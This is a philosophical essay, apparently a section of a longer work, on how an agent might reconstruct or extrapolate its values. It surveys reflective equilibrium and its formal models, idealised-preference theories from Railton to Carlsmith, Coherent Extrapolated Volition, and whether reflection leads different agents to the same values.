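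Daniels required a person to have grounds for a background theory besides the judgements that already support the principle, because otherwise the theory can seem to add more support than it does. Suppose the agent defends "avoid death" with the theory that it naturally seeks survival. If its only evidence is that it runs from wolves and stays back from cliffs, the theory adds no support. Biology could provide independent evidence, but only about where the agent's fears of wolves and cliffs came from.

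### Whether one case can change a general belief

Reflective equilibrium assumes that people will revise a principle when it conflicts with their judgment about a case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested this with the Transplant dilemma, in which the only way to save five dying patients is to kill one person for their organs. Nearly everyone thinks the killing would be wrong, yet most people also agree that in life-or-death situations one should always "take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

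In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. The last story was Transplant for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on an unnumbered slider, and 67 of them rated it again about six hours later. Among those 67, the Transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations right after the stories and by 0.59 after the delay.

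People might have lowered their ratings only to look consistent with the answer they had just given, so Horne and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some participants rated the principle only after a six-hour delay. Of 373 people, 117 completed both parts and stayed in the analysis. The first result held up. Right after the stories, a random member of the control group had about an 82% chance of agreeing with the principle more strongly than a random member of the Transplant group, and six hours later the chance was 80%. Among people who gave only the later rating, it was 67%, where 50% would mean no difference. So some people seem to have revised their belief even though no one asked them to rate the principle right after the stories.

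About two-thirds of the participants never returned, though their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who did. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the evidence for a change comes from comparing groups. Horne and colleagues also mention that some people may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". Those people would have discovered what the principle covers rather than changed their minds about it. The same is largely true of an agent that adopts "avoid death" and only later realises that this favours a thousand years of unconsciousness.

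The experiments suggest that a judgement about a case can weaken a principle, which supports one half of the method. They weren't designed to test whether people also give up judgements for the sake of a principle, or whether they would still hold the revised belief after hearing about cases that favour the old one.

### A formal model

Critics have long complained that terms such as "fit" and "equilibrium" are vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, defined them exactly enough for a computer to carry out the method. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with fixed logical relations between them. The agent's commitments, *C*, are the sentences it accepts. Its theory, *T*, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. *C*₀ is the set of commitments it had at the start. The score of a position is

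*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = *a* · *A*(*C*, *T*) + *s* · *S*(*T*) + *f* · *F*(*C* | *C*₀),

where *A* measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, *S* how systematic the theory is, and *F* how faithful the commitments are to the initial ones. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* are at least zero and add up to 1.

Account, faithfulness and systematicity each equal 1 − *x*², where *x* is a shortfall calculated differently for each measure. For account, the penalty is 1 point for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view. The shortfall *x* is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. For faithfulness, the penalty is 1 point for every initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed, and the total is divided by the same number of sentences.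 For systematicity, *x* is one less than the number of principles, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content, which includes the principles and everything they imply.

Two features of these definitions matter for extrapolation. A theory with a single principle gets a perfect systematicity score, no matter how little follows from it. Adding commitments never reduces faithfulness, as long as the agent keeps the old ones.

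The computer finds the theory with the highest *Z* for the current commitments, then the commitments with the highest *Z* for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. If several candidates tie and the current one is not among them, it picks one at random. The process always ends, because every change raises *Z* and the number of possible positions is finite.

Beisbart and colleagues leave the sentences in their examples abstract, but one example fits an agent that isn't sure whether it has been avoiding pain or death. Suppose it starts with these five goals:

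1. Avoid nettles.
2. Refuse a painful operation, even if it would save my life.
3. Keep away from leopards.
4. Refuse a painkiller that would kill me.
5. Leave a cave that is filling with a painless, deadly gas.

It could adopt the principle "choose what hurts least", which implies goals 1, 2 and 3 but favours taking the lethal painkiller. Or it could adopt "choose what is least likely to kill me", which implies goals 3, 4 and 5 but favours having the operation. It can't consistently adopt both.

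With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, two theories tie for first. One consists of the principle about death plus "avoid nettles", and the other of the principle about pain plus "leave the cave". Suppose the computer happens to pick the first. The agent then changes its mind about the operation to fit the theory, and *Z* is 0.987. Removing "avoid nettles" from the theory leaves a single principle and raises *Z* to 0.991. Finally, the agent gives up its own view about nettles, *Z* reaches 0.992, and the process ends. If the computer had picked the second theory, the same agent would have refused the operation and taken the lethal painkiller.

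The decision about nettles is also very close. Once the agent has adopted the principle about death and accepted the operation, the definitions imply that giving up its view about nettles improves the score only if *a* is more than three times *f*. Here *a* is 0.35 and *f* is 0.10, so the condition is only just met. If 0.02 of the weight moved from systematicity to faithfulness, the agent would go on avoiding nettles.

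Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random starting positions. In 95% of the runs it reached a position with the highest possible *Z*, and in 75% of those the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. When they kept their four examples and varied the weights at random 500 times, the figures were 88% and 65%. The procedure therefore usually maximises *Z*, but the value of a high *Z* depends on the weights.

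### How the weights decide the result

In position A, the agent keeps every goal it started with, while in position B it has one simple value. The scores for both positions are invented.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Total with weights 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep every goal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.635 | 0.92 |
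| B: one simple value | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.815 |

For the first set of weights, A scores 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.635, and B wins easily. A wins when most of the weight is on faithfulness. In general, A wins only if 0.25*f* is greater than 0.1*a* + 0.5*s*. An agent that weighted all three measures equally would choose B.

B's faithfulness score of 0.75 allows for a great deal of change, because the published measure squares the shortfall. An agent that started with a view on each of a topic's eight questions could reverse four of those views and still score 1 − (4/8)² = 0.75.

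Beisbart and colleagues leave open what the weights should be. They consider whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights should depend on the topic, and whether each person may choose their own. The last option covers the most cases of people changing their views but gives the least guidance. Whether an agent may give up music for the sake of prosperity depends mostly on the weights.

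Brandt objected in 1985 that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. On this model, whether the objection holds depends on the weights. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One only tidies up the initial commitments, and the other drops one at random if they are inconsistent and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Across 11,250 set-ups, the model was clearly less conservative than these procedures only for certain weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity. Freivogel counts this as a success for the method. An agent wanting to keep its original values should probably avoid those weights.

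These results are also hard to generalise. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested several variants of the model and found that their behaviour depended crucially on the details of the set-up.

### Whether people would reach the same equilibrium

If people start from different goals, they may end up with different principles. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the formal model to find out how often this happens. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions, for a total of 26,000 set-ups. He weighted account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. He counted only full equilibria, in which *Z* is as high as possible and the theory implies exactly the agent's commitments.

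Of the set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of these led to only one. In the rest, a single agent with fixed weights and fixed starting commitments could reach different equilibria because of ties. Two agents agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 27% of these pairs.

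The agents did move closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments someone could accept together without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. In another test, Freivogel ran the model from every possible starting position for 30 sets of logical relations. The median number of starting positions that led to a full equilibrium was 870, but the median number of different equilibria they reached was only 22. Even so, for every sentence in every set, some equilibrium included the sentence and another included its negation.

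Freivogel suggests that systematicity produces much of this agreement. Further simulations supported him, as the share of compatible results was higher when systematicity had more weight. Agreement is therefore not a reliable sign of a shared underlying purpose, since agents may agree because only a few simple theories are available, whatever purposes their goals served.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) are more pessimistic in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. In their simulation, agents meet cases one at a time, as people do. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and an agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance for how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule or change the tolerance. Groups of ten agents with different starting rules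 typically reached nearly ten different equilibria.

Agents that shared a starting rule still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to respond differently. They agreed well only when they also handled conflicts and ranked the features of cases in the same way, had the same number of intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order. An agent that takes many of its old goals seriously would presumably face the same problem, since it has more conflicts to resolve and more ways to resolve them.

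People's judgements are less haphazard than the intuitions in most of these simulations, which followed no pattern. When Baumgaertner and Lassiter added a pattern by making one feature necessary for accepting a case, convergence improved only for agents with few intuitions. The simulated agents also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that discussion would help convergence a great deal.

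### Objections and replies

Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that the strength of a person's moral belief gives no reason to think it credible. If so, making such beliefs coherent may produce only a coherent fiction. Singer (2005) gave a more specific reason for doubt. He thinks people recoil from pushing a man in front of a trolley because humans could kill at close range throughout their evolution but could not divert a trolley. He considers this difference morally irrelevant.

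Defenders of wide equilibrium can accept Singer's point and use it, because an evolutionary explanation is one of the background theories that a person should consider. T. M. Scanlon replies to Brandt that the justification comes from examining one's judgements and perhaps changing them, so the judgements don't have to be credible at the start. There may also be no alternative, since Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgement somewhere. These replies work fairly well for a person with a few bad judgements among many good ones, but they help less if most of the judgements are bad and support one another.

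Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath press that point in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Someone might sincerely and calmly judge that people are sometimes required to kill at random, and might follow the method faultlessly without giving up that judgement. Kelly and McGrath think the method is too weak unless people start from judgements they are justified in holding. Most defenders of the method reject this requirement because they think people can find out which judgements are justified only by weighing all the relevant theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that compares this person to a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism, whose unreasonable findings do not discredit scientific procedure.

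In its radical version, the method also lets a person revise every one of their initial judgements. Singer complains that a method which can absorb any criticism, including criticisms of itself, is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method still forbids anyone to declare one class of judgements justified before the process begins, or to bar another class from it. This defence succeeds, but it leaves an agent with almost no guidance on whether to keep its attachment to music or its principle of prosperity when the two conflict.

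Scanlon also replies to the objection that people reach different equilibria. Following the method conscientiously does not guarantee that a person's principles are justified. When two people disagree, they should look for the point where they diverged and ask whether either made a worse decision there. If neither did, their conflicting views may be equally justified. Scanlon considers this a form of pluralism, which an outsider could still assess objectively.

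These objections apply differently to an agent that only wants to know what it valued. Bad starting points are not a problem for it, since a faithful reconstruction of cruel goals should be cruel. It also isn't a problem that other people reach different equilibria, if they started with different goals. But it is a problem that the agent itself could have reached a different equilibrium, as in the painkiller example, because then its original goals did not determine the result.

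### Preserving values or justifying them

For Rawls and Daniels, reflective equilibrium is mainly a way of justifying moral principles. But Rawls's original interest was close to preservation. He wanted principles that describe a person's sense of justice, and he called the inquiry "a kind of psychology". The formal model includes both aims. Beisbart and colleagues mention two reasons for valuing faithfulness to initial commitments, neither of which treats keeping one's old values as worthwhile in itself. The commitments may have some credibility, and a person who moves too far from them has changed the subject.

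Preserving an agent's values and finding justified ones are different tasks, whatever weights are chosen, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose an agent grew up despising the people of the next valley, and this contempt fits well with its other goals. To preserve its values, it should look for a principle that includes the contempt. But if it wants justified values and learns that the neighbours are much like its own people, it should probably drop the contempt and accept a lower score for faithfulness.

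Putting all the weight on one measure doesn't work either. Beisbart and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about faithfulness never changes its commitments. This preserves everything, but the agent learns nothing about what its goals have in common. If it cares about faithfulness and systematicity but not about account, it keeps all its old commitments alongside a systematic theory that may be unrelated to them.

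An agent can score perfectly on faithfulness and still have lost something. If an agent starts by keeping away from wolves and later adds "promote everyone's prosperity", its score doesn't drop as long as it still accepts that it should keep away from wolves, even though it now cares about different beneficiaries and avoids wolves for a different reason. Similarly, Stocker's hospital visitor could endorse every visit he ever made to a friend, and bring all of them under a principle of duty, without lowering his score.

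An agent could adapt reflective equilibrium to preserve its goals by giving faithfulness most of the weight, counting the judgements it makes when frightened, and adding a beneficiary only when its own earlier judgements support the change. It would then reach human prosperity only if it already cared about people in general, as it might discover by thinking about the neighbour's child. If it instead used the method to find goals it could justify, it could reach human prosperity without having cared about anyone else at the start, provided it found the arguments convincing.

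## Idealised preferences: what a better informed self would want

Reflective equilibrium starts from the judgements an agent can make now, and some of these may be based on ignorance. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. To allow for such cases, many philosophers hold that a person's good, or even value itself, depends on what someone would want under ideal conditions.

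Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions behind these theories. One is that a thing can be good for someone only if it is connected to what does or could motivate them. The other is that people's motives improve when they learn more. The first intuition suits an agent that wants to stay faithful to its old goals, but under the second, a better informed version of the agent might overrule those goals.

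### Who is idealised, and what stays the same

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) gives an account of moral judgements in which, roughly, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or special attachments, and is dispassionate and consistent. In other respects the observer is a normal human being, with ordinary human psychology but no particular person's loves and fears. Such an observer might well approve of promoting human prosperity. But Firth's definition excludes all special attachments, including an agent's attachment to its own life, so this approval would be no evidence of what the agent wanted when it ran from wolves.

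Richard Brandt's account preserves much more of the individual. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly calls relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, which changes desires only by improving the person's grasp of the facts. For example, a man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child would keep picturing the hundreds of dogs that have never bitten him. If his fear faded, it was irrational. But if W. E. Leonard's terror of leaving home had survived the same treatment, Brandt would have had to call it rational.

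Peter Railton's 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), is about what is good for a particular person. He imagines giving someone complete, vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. This improved self then acts as an adviser, saying what it would want its ordinary self to want if it were in that self's actual position, with the same circumstances and constitution. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would help him. The informed Lonnie may not be thirsty, but he would want the sick Lonnie to want clear liquids.

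In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis argued that something is a value if we would want to want it, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A smoker may crave a cigarette but, after imagining it fully, wish the craving would go away. Lewis idealised people's imagination but left their other dispositions as they are, and Sobel notes that he did not require them to know every truth.

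In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that a person has reason to do what their fully rational self would want them to do in their actual circumstances. That self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made its desires more coherent, so its desires may differ from the person's own. Smith thought that all fully rational people would want the same things done in any given circumstances, so a person's starting desires have less influence than in Railton's account.

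### What the adviser would want the predator-avoider to want

Suppose the agent in the running example fears wolves, cliffs and rotten meat, and cares about little except its own life. Its adviser knows that a wolf behind thick glass is harmless and that an odourless gas is leaking into the cave. It also knows that fear works faster than calculating risk. So the adviser would probably want the agent to keep fearing wolves, relax in front of the glass and leave any cave that makes it drowsy. The adviser would also want the agent to refuse a thousand years of permanent unconsciousness, unless the agent really wants bare survival.

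The adviser can give all this advice without wanting the agent to adopt "avoid death" as a goal. An agent that thinks only about wolves may live longer than one that thinks about mortality. On Railton's account, then, it may be good for the agent to keep its derived goals with only minor corrections.

Human prosperity is harder to derive this way. If the adviser differs from the agent only in what it knows and how well it reasons about means, it shares the agent's ultimate ends, which concern the agent's own safety. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, interprets Railton this way and asks what the adviser then adds. A commenter replied that a large amount of new information might change someone's ultimate ends too. According to the blogger, Railton said much the same when asked.

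The author was not satisfied and imagined a quirk in human psychology that would give people an ultimate desire to count blades of grass if they learned every fact about snails. It would be odd to conclude that counting grass is good for them. The commenter suggested, without endorsing the reply, that a defender of such theories could accept this conclusion for people who really were like that. There is little reason to think we are. A well-informed person who knew where the desire came from might also want to lose it.

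If knowing every stranger's life in detail made the adviser care about all of them, the agent would have to ask whether this resembled the grass example. In a later essay quoted in the post, Railton doubts that information could move someone who had no potential sentiment for it to act on. If the agent has some undeveloped sympathy, such as unease at hearing another creature scream, then caring about strangers could grow out of that sympathy, but it would still not be what the fear of wolves was about.

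Even an adviser that cared about everyone might not want the agent to do the same, since somebody living in a cave would do the most good close to home, as Mill and Sidgwick thought most people did. The adviser might also recommend caring about others because lonely people live worse lives, and then the concern would be good for the agent whether or not it reconstructed anything. Sobel points out that these theories usually exclude some informed desires from a person's good, since otherwise nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own good for someone else's. Railton's separate account of moral rightness counts the interests of everyone affected equally, and human prosperity fits that account much better than it fits his account of what is good for one person.

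The advice can also be distorted when the adviser imagines itself in the other person's position. The 2007 post gives the example of a man whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was. His adviser shares this desire but is far more intelligent, so having his ordinary mind would be a huge decline for it. It would therefore want to be dead in his position, although the man himself has not declined. One remedy is to interpret the desire as being about the man's actual abilities, so that the adviser only wants not to be stupider than he is. This seems to solve the problem, but somebody has to decide what a desire was about before the adviser can share it.

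### Comparing whole lives

An adviser has to know what each possible life would be like, and it isn't clear that any single mind could. Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes the appealing idea of a bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. The forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument by going through the ways an adviser might learn about a life.

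The better informed self could learn about each possible life by reading an accurate description, but some experiences may reveal things that a description leaves out. It could live the lives one after another, but the earlier lives would change how it experienced the later ones. After a thousand lives, it could no longer experience a first kiss the way someone who has never kissed anyone does. If it forgot each life before starting the next, it would experience each one properly, but at the end it would have to remember all of them together, and its verdicts along the way might conflict. For example, it might pity people in towns while living as a solitary hunter, then pity the hunter while living in a town.

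The post credits Anton Tupa with the reply that an adviser could judge a life well from propositional knowledge, without taking on the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell replies that a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise. People compare flavours of ice cream although they can't taste two at once with a fresh palate. A commenter on the post easily judges a day spent reading a good book to be better than one spent being beaten up by baboons. Another commenter answers that recognising one program that obviously stops doesn't solve the general problem of telling which programs stop.

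Sobel's argument counts against a complete ranking of lives, but a person rarely needs one, and Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape the objection. Loeb sees a danger in limiting the information, because if only the science of a person's own day counted, their good would depend on when they lived. In the running example, the hard comparison is between a life spent keeping oneself safe and a life spent on other people's prosperity. Someone who has lived for others may find the cautious life cramped, and the cautious agent may think a life spent on others is reckless. An adviser that had lived both lives might sincerely reach both verdicts and have no neutral way to combine them.

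What an adviser wants can also depend on how they learn the facts. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) argues that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they represent them. An agent might learn about a famine from a table of deaths or from a film about one family. Both could be accurate, and requiring the most vivid portrayal doesn't determine which family the film should follow.

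### Whether the ideal self has any authority

Even if these difficulties disappeared and the adviser gave a clear answer, the agent could still ask why it should listen. In one of Brandt's examples, a Harvard professor is deciding whether to take a job in Los Angeles, and Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer it after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman questions whether the answer settles what to do, since the professor could accept that he would want the job after therapy but regard this as only a fact about the effects of therapy.

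Rosati objects that acquiring so much knowledge might change the adviser's personality. People normally trust advice from someone whose judgement they respect, and the agent might not respect the judgement of its omniscient descendant. Sobel, whom Murphy quotes, adds that the human limits these theories remove help shape how people value things at all. Much of what the agent values about its child may depend on knowing that it could lose the child. An adviser that knows exactly how everything turns out might no longer understand this.

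In the 1994 paper, Sobel also suggested that an ideal adviser might despise its ordinary self and wish it dead. *Against utilitarianism* dismisses this as treating an ideal being like a flawed human. The dismissal is too quick if the adviser develops from a human being, but a theorist can also respond by specifying that the adviser still cares about its ordinary self.

Railton designed his theory partly so that a person's good would not be "intolerably alienating". Sobel thinks the theory can meet this aim even when it overrules the person's actual desires. His example is butter pecan ice cream, which might suit him very well even though he has never wanted it. Similarly, a visitor who asks locals to recommend a restaurant doesn't feel that their advice comes from an alien will.

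The restaurant example works because the visitor can taste the food and agree. An agent that adopts human prosperity on its adviser's word may never come to agree unless its tastes change first. Zhuang raises a related objection with the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign country while a music festival goes on near his apartment. A fully informed David might love music and want him to go, but if the actual David has no feeling for music, it is hard to see how going would benefit him. Railton could reply that the adviser must consider the actual David, and would not send him to a festival he could not enjoy. That reply is convincing, but it also prevents the adviser from recommending human prosperity to an agent unable to care about anyone else.

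### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies consulting improved desires. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check their watch's battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a dying battery. Similarly, improving a person's desires makes sense if desires are a means of detecting what is good, but the theorists in question believe that desires make things good. In Enoch's view, their only motive for improving the desires is to avoid embarrassing results, such as the doomed marriage.

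Sobel replies that the improvement is needed to make people accurate about the option, and that this doesn't require an independent fact about its value. A careful tester who wants to find out someone's favourite ice cream has them cleanse their palate between flavours and varies the order, so that they taste each flavour as it is. The tester doesn't need to know the favourite in advance. Likewise, when someone wants a thing they badly misunderstand, they want it as they imagine it and, in a sense, not as it is.

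Enoch also claimed that these theorists should start from actual desires, because they aim to connect a person's good with the person as they are. Sobel replied that the advice "try it, you might like it" appeals to the actual person too. Enoch conceded that his argument does not refute one version of their view, in which the theorist admits to revising the ordinary idea of value instead of analysing it. Several of the best-known theories are of this kind.

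Sobel's reply works, but it justifies only some kinds of idealisation. Suppose the agent accepts a thousand more years because it pictures itself hunting, and then learns that it will be unconscious throughout. Correcting the picture respects what it wanted. No similar argument shows that the agent must become more consistent, more empathetic or impartial, since none of these is a fact about the option. Donald Hubin would idealise less. He would keep whatever a person already wants for its own sake and use information only to find means to it. In his view, disappointment on getting something is a sign that the person never wanted it for itself. Hubin's rule may be the safest for an agent worried about faithfulness, but it will be hard to apply if the agent does not know which of its goals are ends.

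### Carlsmith on choosing a procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was sympathetic to these theories, discussed them in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He starts with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in one identifiable part of its program. An engineer could make the robot far more intelligent and check that this part stayed the same. But the engineer could already read the goal there, so nobody would need an ideal version of the robot to find out what it valued.

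People have a tangle of desires, beliefs, habits and second thoughts, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. Carlsmith points out that a theorist can't require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because according to the theory their values are whatever the procedure produces. This is a serious problem for judging whether an extrapolation was faithful, since there are no separate original values to compare with the result.

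Preferences based on a factual mistake look easy to correct, as when a man wants his puppy to be happy and then learns that it is a robot with no feelings. But a woman who campaigns for a cause might learn that her enthusiasm came from a wish to impress a friend. Another person might have a sadistic wish for a colleague to fail, and also wish not to have it. Information about the world doesn't determine which of these attitudes should take priority. Carlsmith suspects that the theory gets some of its appeal from cases like the puppy, although most of the difficulty is in cases like the other two.

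He then imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns, for reasons it can't explain to an ordinary human. The ordinary Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. The being may have understood something wonderful, or it may have become an alien that started out as him.

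A smaller case raises the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her too. If being fully informed requires reading everything, her ideal self is an egoist. She would now call that change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would call it an insight.

Carlsmith considers three ways to identify the right procedure. One is to find a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it. Full information is the best candidate, but it doesn't settle conflicts between basic values, and the results may depend on the order in which the person learns things. It also offers little guidance on questions such as how much weight to give simplicity in reflective equilibrium.

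Another way to choose a method of reflection is to use the one the person already favours. But many people favour none, or are as divided about methods as about everything else. This approach also ranks a person's opinion about how to reflect above their love of their children, without explaining why. And it means that someone who chose a method while badly informed could never count as having chosen wrongly.

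The remaining way is to use the procedure that the person would favour if idealised, but then the result depends on which idealisation comes first. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the procedure that produced them is too weak a test, because a woman brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help either. Ten copies of a person might spend a thousand years considering each step, but a hundred copies might find a mistake that the ten had missed, and no number is a natural place to stop.

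Carlsmith thinks ideal selves can still be useful. They may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks, and what nearly all of them reject is probably a mistake. People could also tolerate some vagueness, as they do with the word "bald". But he thinks people cannot simply discover who they would become and obey that self. They have to decide which possible selves to trust, and that decision partly creates their values. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow it.

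He prefers to consult an imaginary ghost of himself, which can travel anywhere and see how people live but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it because he can still recognise it. If the ghost built a civilisation of other ghosts and they became steadily stranger, he would trust them less. At some point he would have to decide whether they had gone wrong, because he could no longer discover it.

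An agent deciding between survival and prosperity must also choose which better informed self to consult. It could consult one that has studied every way of dying, or one that has spent a century among strangers. Each might be fully informed by some reasonable standard, and the agent's choice between them largely determines which value it ends up with. The agent may have good reasons for its choice, but it can't then say that it had wanted prosperity all along. Carlsmith admits that he has no finished account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

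A commenter added that people can lose something they value by deferring to reflection. A parent who is certain that their child matters could, through reflection, give up a value they would have fought to keep. Someone with no firm values may have nothing to lose, because they gain if reflection converges, and if it doesn't, every outcome is equally good.

### Acting on what humanity would want

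In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's idealised wishes. These are roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI would act where these wishes agree, and would extrapolate and interpret them in the way people wish.

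In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects his wish for the diamond. Yudkowsky recognised that most cases are harder. He used "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, "muddle" for how far it conflicts with itself, and "distance" for how difficult it would be to explain to the present person. The wish for box B has almost no distance, because Fred would agree as soon as he was told where the diamond is. The distance would be large if the predator-avoider had to acquire a new concern for strangers before it could understand why it should want human prosperity.

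Yudkowsky's proposal shares some problems with theories about a person's good. It relies both on who we wish we were and on how we would wish the extrapolation to go, so Carlsmith's questions about actual and idealised attitudes apply to it. Sobel's argument about comparing lives applies less directly. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* distinguishes asking ideal selves which ethical theory to use from adopting a theory that ranks lives by what ideal selves think of them, and understands Yudkowsky's proposal as the first. Ideal selves could agree to ban torture, for example, without ranking every possible life.

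### When different starting values lead to the same result

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on people's wishes agreeing to some extent, and it is tempting to take agreement as a sign that reflection has found what everybody really wanted. It may be a sign of the opposite. Suppose a number *x* between 0 and 1 represents how much an agent cares about its own survival compared with everybody's prosperity, and each round of reflection moves *x* a tenth of the way towards some point *p*. After *n* rounds,

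*x*ₙ = *p* + 0.9ⁿ(*x*₀ − *p*).

If an egoist starts at 1, an altruist starts at 0 and *p* is 0.2, both are within 0.005 of 0.2 after 50 rounds. If the procedure had pulled towards 0.7, they would have agreed on 0.7 instead. Someone who saw only the results could therefore learn a lot about the procedure but almost nothing about where either agent started.

In the comments on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, a post about whether an AI's goals would survive a sudden growth in its abilities, one commenter doubts that modern people share the values of people who lived 500 years ago, some of whom burned cats alive for entertainment. Love and laughter have lasted, but calling those the real human values after seeing which ones lasted proves nothing. Another commenter thinks that, on reflection, people from the past would accept something modern people could live with, such as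 burning fake cats, but acknowledges that this depends heavily on extrapolating their values.

One commenter in the thread uses the term "generic value hypothesis" for the idea that many agents with apparently different wishes would arrive at similar values after extrapolation. The commenter finds this most plausible for agents without firm, clearly defined goals, because the procedure then influences the result more than their initial attitudes do. But the commenter doubts that human and AI values would converge closely enough for AIs to use the universe in a way that humanity would value highly. Another participant expects morality to diverge as computing power grows, arguing that facts can't determine values.

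Agents can converge without giving up any of their ends. Two people who disagree about a medicine, for example, may agree once they learn that it doesn't work. Agents may also agree because they shared some values from the start. One commenter argues that many differences in values between cultures are really different strategies for achieving prosperity, safety, happiness and life satisfaction. One could check whether the result depends on the starting values by imagining different ones. If humans who hated company would end up with different values after reflection, then the love of company affects the result. But if an agent that only feared wolves and an agent that only wanted paperclips would both end up valuing human prosperity, their original motives had little to do with the result. A moral realist could regard this as success, since both agents might have discovered what is truly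 good, but neither could say that it had reconstructed its own motives.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether people in a future with advanced AI would come to agree on what makes the future good and would want to bring it about. It gives reasons to expect only limited convergence, even after an enormous amount of reflection. People now widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of them and technology can produce very specific kinds of life, a person who values pleasure may want undisturbed bliss, while somebody who values satisfied preferences may want a life full of projects.

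Present agreement may also come partly from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation and the Church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same place will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

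If two people start at the same point and each takes *n* one-metre steps in random directions, the average squared distance between them is 2*n* square metres, so a typical distance is √(2*n*) metres. That is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. Moral reflection is presumably less random, because people give each other reasons and correct mistakes. Forethought agrees that AI advisers could remove many factual errors and obvious slips in reasoning. But people could start from different values, choose different methods of reflection and rely on AI advisers with different personalities, and some will be able to alter their own minds. Some may also have no interest in acting on the conclusions of open-ended reflection.

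So an agent has reason to be careful whether or not it expects convergence. If reflection resembles the random walk, a long enough process makes the agent's final value depend heavily on chance. If it resembles the pull towards *p*, the final value depends on the procedure. A short process in which the agent checks each change against its present concerns would keep more of its starting values, but also more of its mistakes.

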